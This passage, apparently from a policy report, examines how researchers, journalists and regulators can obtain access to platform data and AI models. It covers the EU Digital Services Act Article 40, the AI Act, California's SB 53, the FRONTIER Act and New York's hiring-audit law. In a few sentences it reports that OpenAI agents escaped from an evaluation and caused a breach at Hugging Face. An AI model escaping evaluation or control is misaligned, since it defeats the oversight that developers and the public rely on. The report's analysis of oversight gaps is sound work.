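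Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse access here than in a negotiation with an AI developer. Under the regulation, commercial concerns do not automatically justify a refusal, but they can justify changing how the researcher sees the data. For example, the coordinator can require her to work in a secure environment from which she can't copy anything. It can also consider a proposed non-disclosure agreement, which might limit how much of the raw data she can publish.

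The procedure is slow even if everyone meets the deadlines. The coordinator's first decision can take 16 weeks. An objection and the ruling on it can add about four weeks, and mediation another 13, for a total of nearly eight months. That may suit an academic studying several years of posts, but an AI company could replace a model in that time.

The researcher also can't surprise the company, because the coordinator publishes the topic, the company's name and a description of the data. This warning matters less for logs than for live tests, because a company would have to falsify its records to hide what its chatbot said last year.

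### Who is left out

The journalist investigating dieting advice would probably not qualify. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) explains that a research organization's primary goal must be scientific research or teaching that involves research. A nonprofit research institute might meet that definition, but a newspaper or an ordinary campaign group would not.

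Researchers at nonprofits can use another part of Article 40 to obtain data that is publicly accessible on a platform, such as public posts. But they apply to the company instead of a coordinator, which gives the company a chance to obstruct them. The Weizenbaum Institute reports that in the first year, researchers encountered inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data.

Hartmann and colleagues wanted the European Commission to use a regulation like the one it adopted in 2025 to give campaign groups and investigative journalists access to platform data. The 2025 regulation still requires every applicant for non-public data to belong to a research organization. That requirement comes from the Digital Services Act itself, so removing it would probably take new legislation.

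A reporter could work with a university researcher, but the reporter would have little control over the investigation. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) says that researchers may use the data only for research on systemic risks. If the researcher noticed that one executive had repeatedly overruled the safety team, the reporter might not be able to use the researcher's data to pursue the story.

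### Forty-nine applications and one fine

By May 19, 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications for non-public data and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). An application filed on the first day would have reached the normal time limit around the end of February. The Commission and the coordinators held the roundtable to help launch the first requests, so it was not yet known how companies would object or whether their data would be complete.

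The Commission achieved more on public data. It opened proceedings against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok, partly over suspected failures to give researchers access. AliExpress made commitments that became binding in June 2025, and in October the Commission reached preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta. A research partner who is refused data can complain or leave, whereas the Commission can impose a fine. In December it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, partly for obstructing researchers and partly for misleading verification badges and an inadequate advertising archive.

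Article 40 gives academics a right to request data about a chatbot only if the Commission has designated the chatbot as a very large service or it is part of a service already designated. Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms* lists the companies covered in July 2025, none of which was a stand-alone chatbot company. But X was covered, and some of the 49 applications concerned AI features. An academic could therefore plausibly ask for X's records of the images Grok made there, which outsiders had to estimate from samples.

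Even a designated chatbot company might not have to provide access to its model. The regulation's examples all concern users, content, advertising and platform operations, and none mentions a language model's weights.

The DSA also requires very large services to have an independent audit every year, but its rules about who does the audit are much weaker. Hartmann and colleagues note that the companies choose their own audit firms, although a firm can't work for the same company for more than ten years in a row. The auditors can inspect data and premises, and the company must follow their recommendations within a month or justify doing something else. In Gujarat, where plants had to change auditors every three years, auditors still filed false reports for the plants that hired them.

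### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act has no equivalent of Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. Hartmann and colleagues consider this a serious gap because the AI Act relies heavily on companies to check themselves. Hiring software and most other "high-risk" AI systems that aren't part of another regulated product need only an internal assessment. Outside assessors can get training data and sometimes the trained model, but only for the limited range of systems the Act requires or allows them to check.

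Hartmann and colleagues argue that internal assessments test whether a company followed the rules, while academics, journalists and campaigners look for people the system has harmed. They cite an investigation of Rotterdam's welfare fraud detection system, which was biased against immigrants. They want the Act to give researchers and civil society access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems.

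The case for compelled access is strongest for systems that outsiders can't use. Anyone can open an account with a chatbot, but a reporter can't send a city government thousands of invented benefit claims to see which ones its fraud model flags. The reporter needs the city's cooperation, a leak or a legal right to access. The security risks are also smaller than for a leading language model, because a stolen welfare fraud model is of little use to a hacker writing malware.

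The Act gives the Commission's AI Office strong powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from the developer. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if the documents aren't enough to determine whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. The office can demand access through an API or by other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set these enforcement powers to begin in August 2026.

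The EU can compel deeper access to a language model than to a social network, but only for its own staff and the experts it appoints. Critics it doesn't appoint have no right to apply for that access.

The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, goes somewhat further, but it is voluntary. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models must use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. The developer appoints these evaluators itself.

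Developers that sign the code also commit to giving some independent evaluators free access after a model's release, and to publishing the criteria for choosing them. They may not retaliate against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing findings, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as protecting users' data. They also may not delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases where publication would add to the danger. This resembles the safe harbor that researchers proposed in 2024, but it protects evaluators the developer has admitted. A company can also avoid the commitments by refusing to sign, as Meta publicly did in 2025.

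### State laws, a pact and a bill

The United States had no federal law like Article 40 in 2026. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that describes the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers revised to resemble California's law, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

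SB 53 also requires developers to report some incidents, but not the Hugging Face breach. Goyal and colleagues note that the law's narrow definition of an incident covers catastrophic risk only when it comes from what a model does outside an evaluation. The OpenAI agents behind the breach had escaped from an evaluation.

In September 2026 President Trump asked AI companies to join a voluntary safety pact. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that Trump called for "tremendous self-policing" and that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Because the pact is voluntary, outsiders can't use it to compel a company to give them access.

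The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would change the most. It would require developers that have large revenues and have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. Developers that had spent at least $10 billion and had much larger revenues would also have to hire an *independent verification organization* to assess whether their precautions were good enough.

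| Law or agreement | Who chooses the outside auditor | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer, if it uses one | A safety framework and model reports, with redactions |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer, if it uses one | Similar safety information, with redactions |
| White House pact | No public rule | No public rule |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | The developer | A summary and a redacted report |
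| FRONTIER Act, verification | The developer, from organizations the government has licensed | A summary and a redacted report |

The verification organizations would have much better terms than METR had at Anthropic in 2026. They could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would have to report any serious limits on what they saw. At least every six months, they would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it before the government read it. The developer could redact the public version only for listed reasons, such as trade secrets or national security, and would have to describe and justify the cuts. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask for a review of any redaction they thought was excessive.

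The verifier would also risk more by softening a report, because it could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe. But the developer would still choose and pay the verifier. Section 5, which sets out the system, doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one when the contract ends. The Commerce Department could probably prohibit this in its regulations.

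Verifiers would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, which leaves a lot of room for generous interpretation. A developer would have to explain within two weeks how it planned to respond to a recommendation, but section 5 doesn't directly require it to adopt one. If the risk was catastrophic and imminent, the verifier would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

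In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said that outside testers can't change companies' behavior without other tools. She wanted a duty to fix deficiencies and a way to tell outsiders about failed safety checks. The bill would provide part of both, but only for catastrophes, defined as single incidents involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It would not cover a chatbot that gave dangerous dieting advice to thousands of teenagers in separate conversations.

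Its definition of a reportable incident is broader than California's because it includes any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt. That would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach. The developer would have to report within 72 hours, but confidentially.

The bill would also bar states from imposing their own rules on auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California and New York laws, and a similar one in Illinois, as targets of this clause. States could still enforce general laws and laws that protect minors, which matter more for the dieting case.

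Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, which went to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). After the Hugging Face breach, one sponsor wanted to add rules on containing AI models, Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. OpenAI supported the bill, Rubio-Licht notes. But none of the AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

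### A mandate that produced few audits

New York City's law on hiring algorithms shows that requiring audits doesn't guarantee that anyone will see them. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results and notify applicants. The employer or its software supplier picks the auditor.

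For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers as job applicants would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3 percent). An applicant at most of these companies would therefore have learned nothing about bias in the software.

These figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that play a large enough part in a hiring decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Nobody outside the company can tell whether an employer with no audit on its website uses no such software, has decided that its software doesn't count, or is ignoring the law. An employer that got a bad result could also decide that the law didn't cover its tool after all and leave the audit unpublished, which may help explain why nearly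 all the published audits met the four-fifths guideline.

The FRONTIER Act would be harder to avoid in this way because it defines who must comply mainly by computing power, revenue and spending. The government would also publish a list of the large developers that had registered, so a reporter could check which of them had failed to post an audit. A hiring law could work more like this if it required every employer above a certain size to state publicly whether it uses such software.

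### When the state is not independent

Giving the government control over access also requires trust in the government. The United States has a small office in the Commerce Department that tests AI models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A director was hired and fired within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

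Critics worried that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more money and attention. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had reported in October, citing The Information, that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the center.

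None of this shows that anyone changed a test result. The Associated Press relied on two anonymous former officials for its account of the new reporting arrangement, and the center could have stopped publishing for other reasons. But outsiders can't check whether the center still tests models honestly if they can't read the results. A developer that disliked a finding would also no longer need to persuade the center's scientists, because it could appeal to the officials above them.

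The same problem could affect the FRONTIER Act. An official appointed by the Commerce Secretary would license the verification organizations and rule on disputed redactions, and the Secretary alone would decide whether to suspend a model. An administration close to the AI industry could license lenient verifiers, while one hostile to a company could use the same powers to punish it. The bill would require Congress's auditors to report each year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry, but not on whether the Commerce Department was independent of the White House. A board whose members served fixed terms and could be removed only for misconduct would be better protected from political pressure.

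Article 40 spreads the power more widely, since each EU country appoints its own coordinator, which must by law be independent. But much of the work still depends on one regulator in Ireland, and the Commission, a political body, decides whether to fine a company that refuses.

### Why a regulator's access is not enough for a journalist

A regulator with full access may still be able to tell the public very little. The FRONTIER Act would exempt verification reports held by the Commerce Department from freedom of information requests. A journalist could read the redacted version on the developer's website, but only officials could request a review of the redactions. If officials agreed with the company or were too busy to object, the journalist would have no way under the bill to challenge the redactions.

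Regulators also choose their own priorities. The journalist could send the department a report of a critical safety incident, but the bill requires officials to review only developers' reports and allows them to review reports from the public. His evidence about dieting advice would also not fit the definition of an incident.

Journalists sometimes need to report on the regulator itself. The former officials who described the pressure on CAISSI spoke to the Associated Press anonymously to protect staff who still worked there. A reporter who depended on the center for access to AI models would have had good reason not to write that article.

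A law could help journalists more directly by making a safe harbor compulsory for good-faith testing of any product the public can use. It could also require regulators to publish their findings after a fixed delay, and let anyone ask an independent judge to review a redaction. It could require large AI companies to regularly publish figures on how often their products fail in specified ways, which journalists could compare with their own test results.
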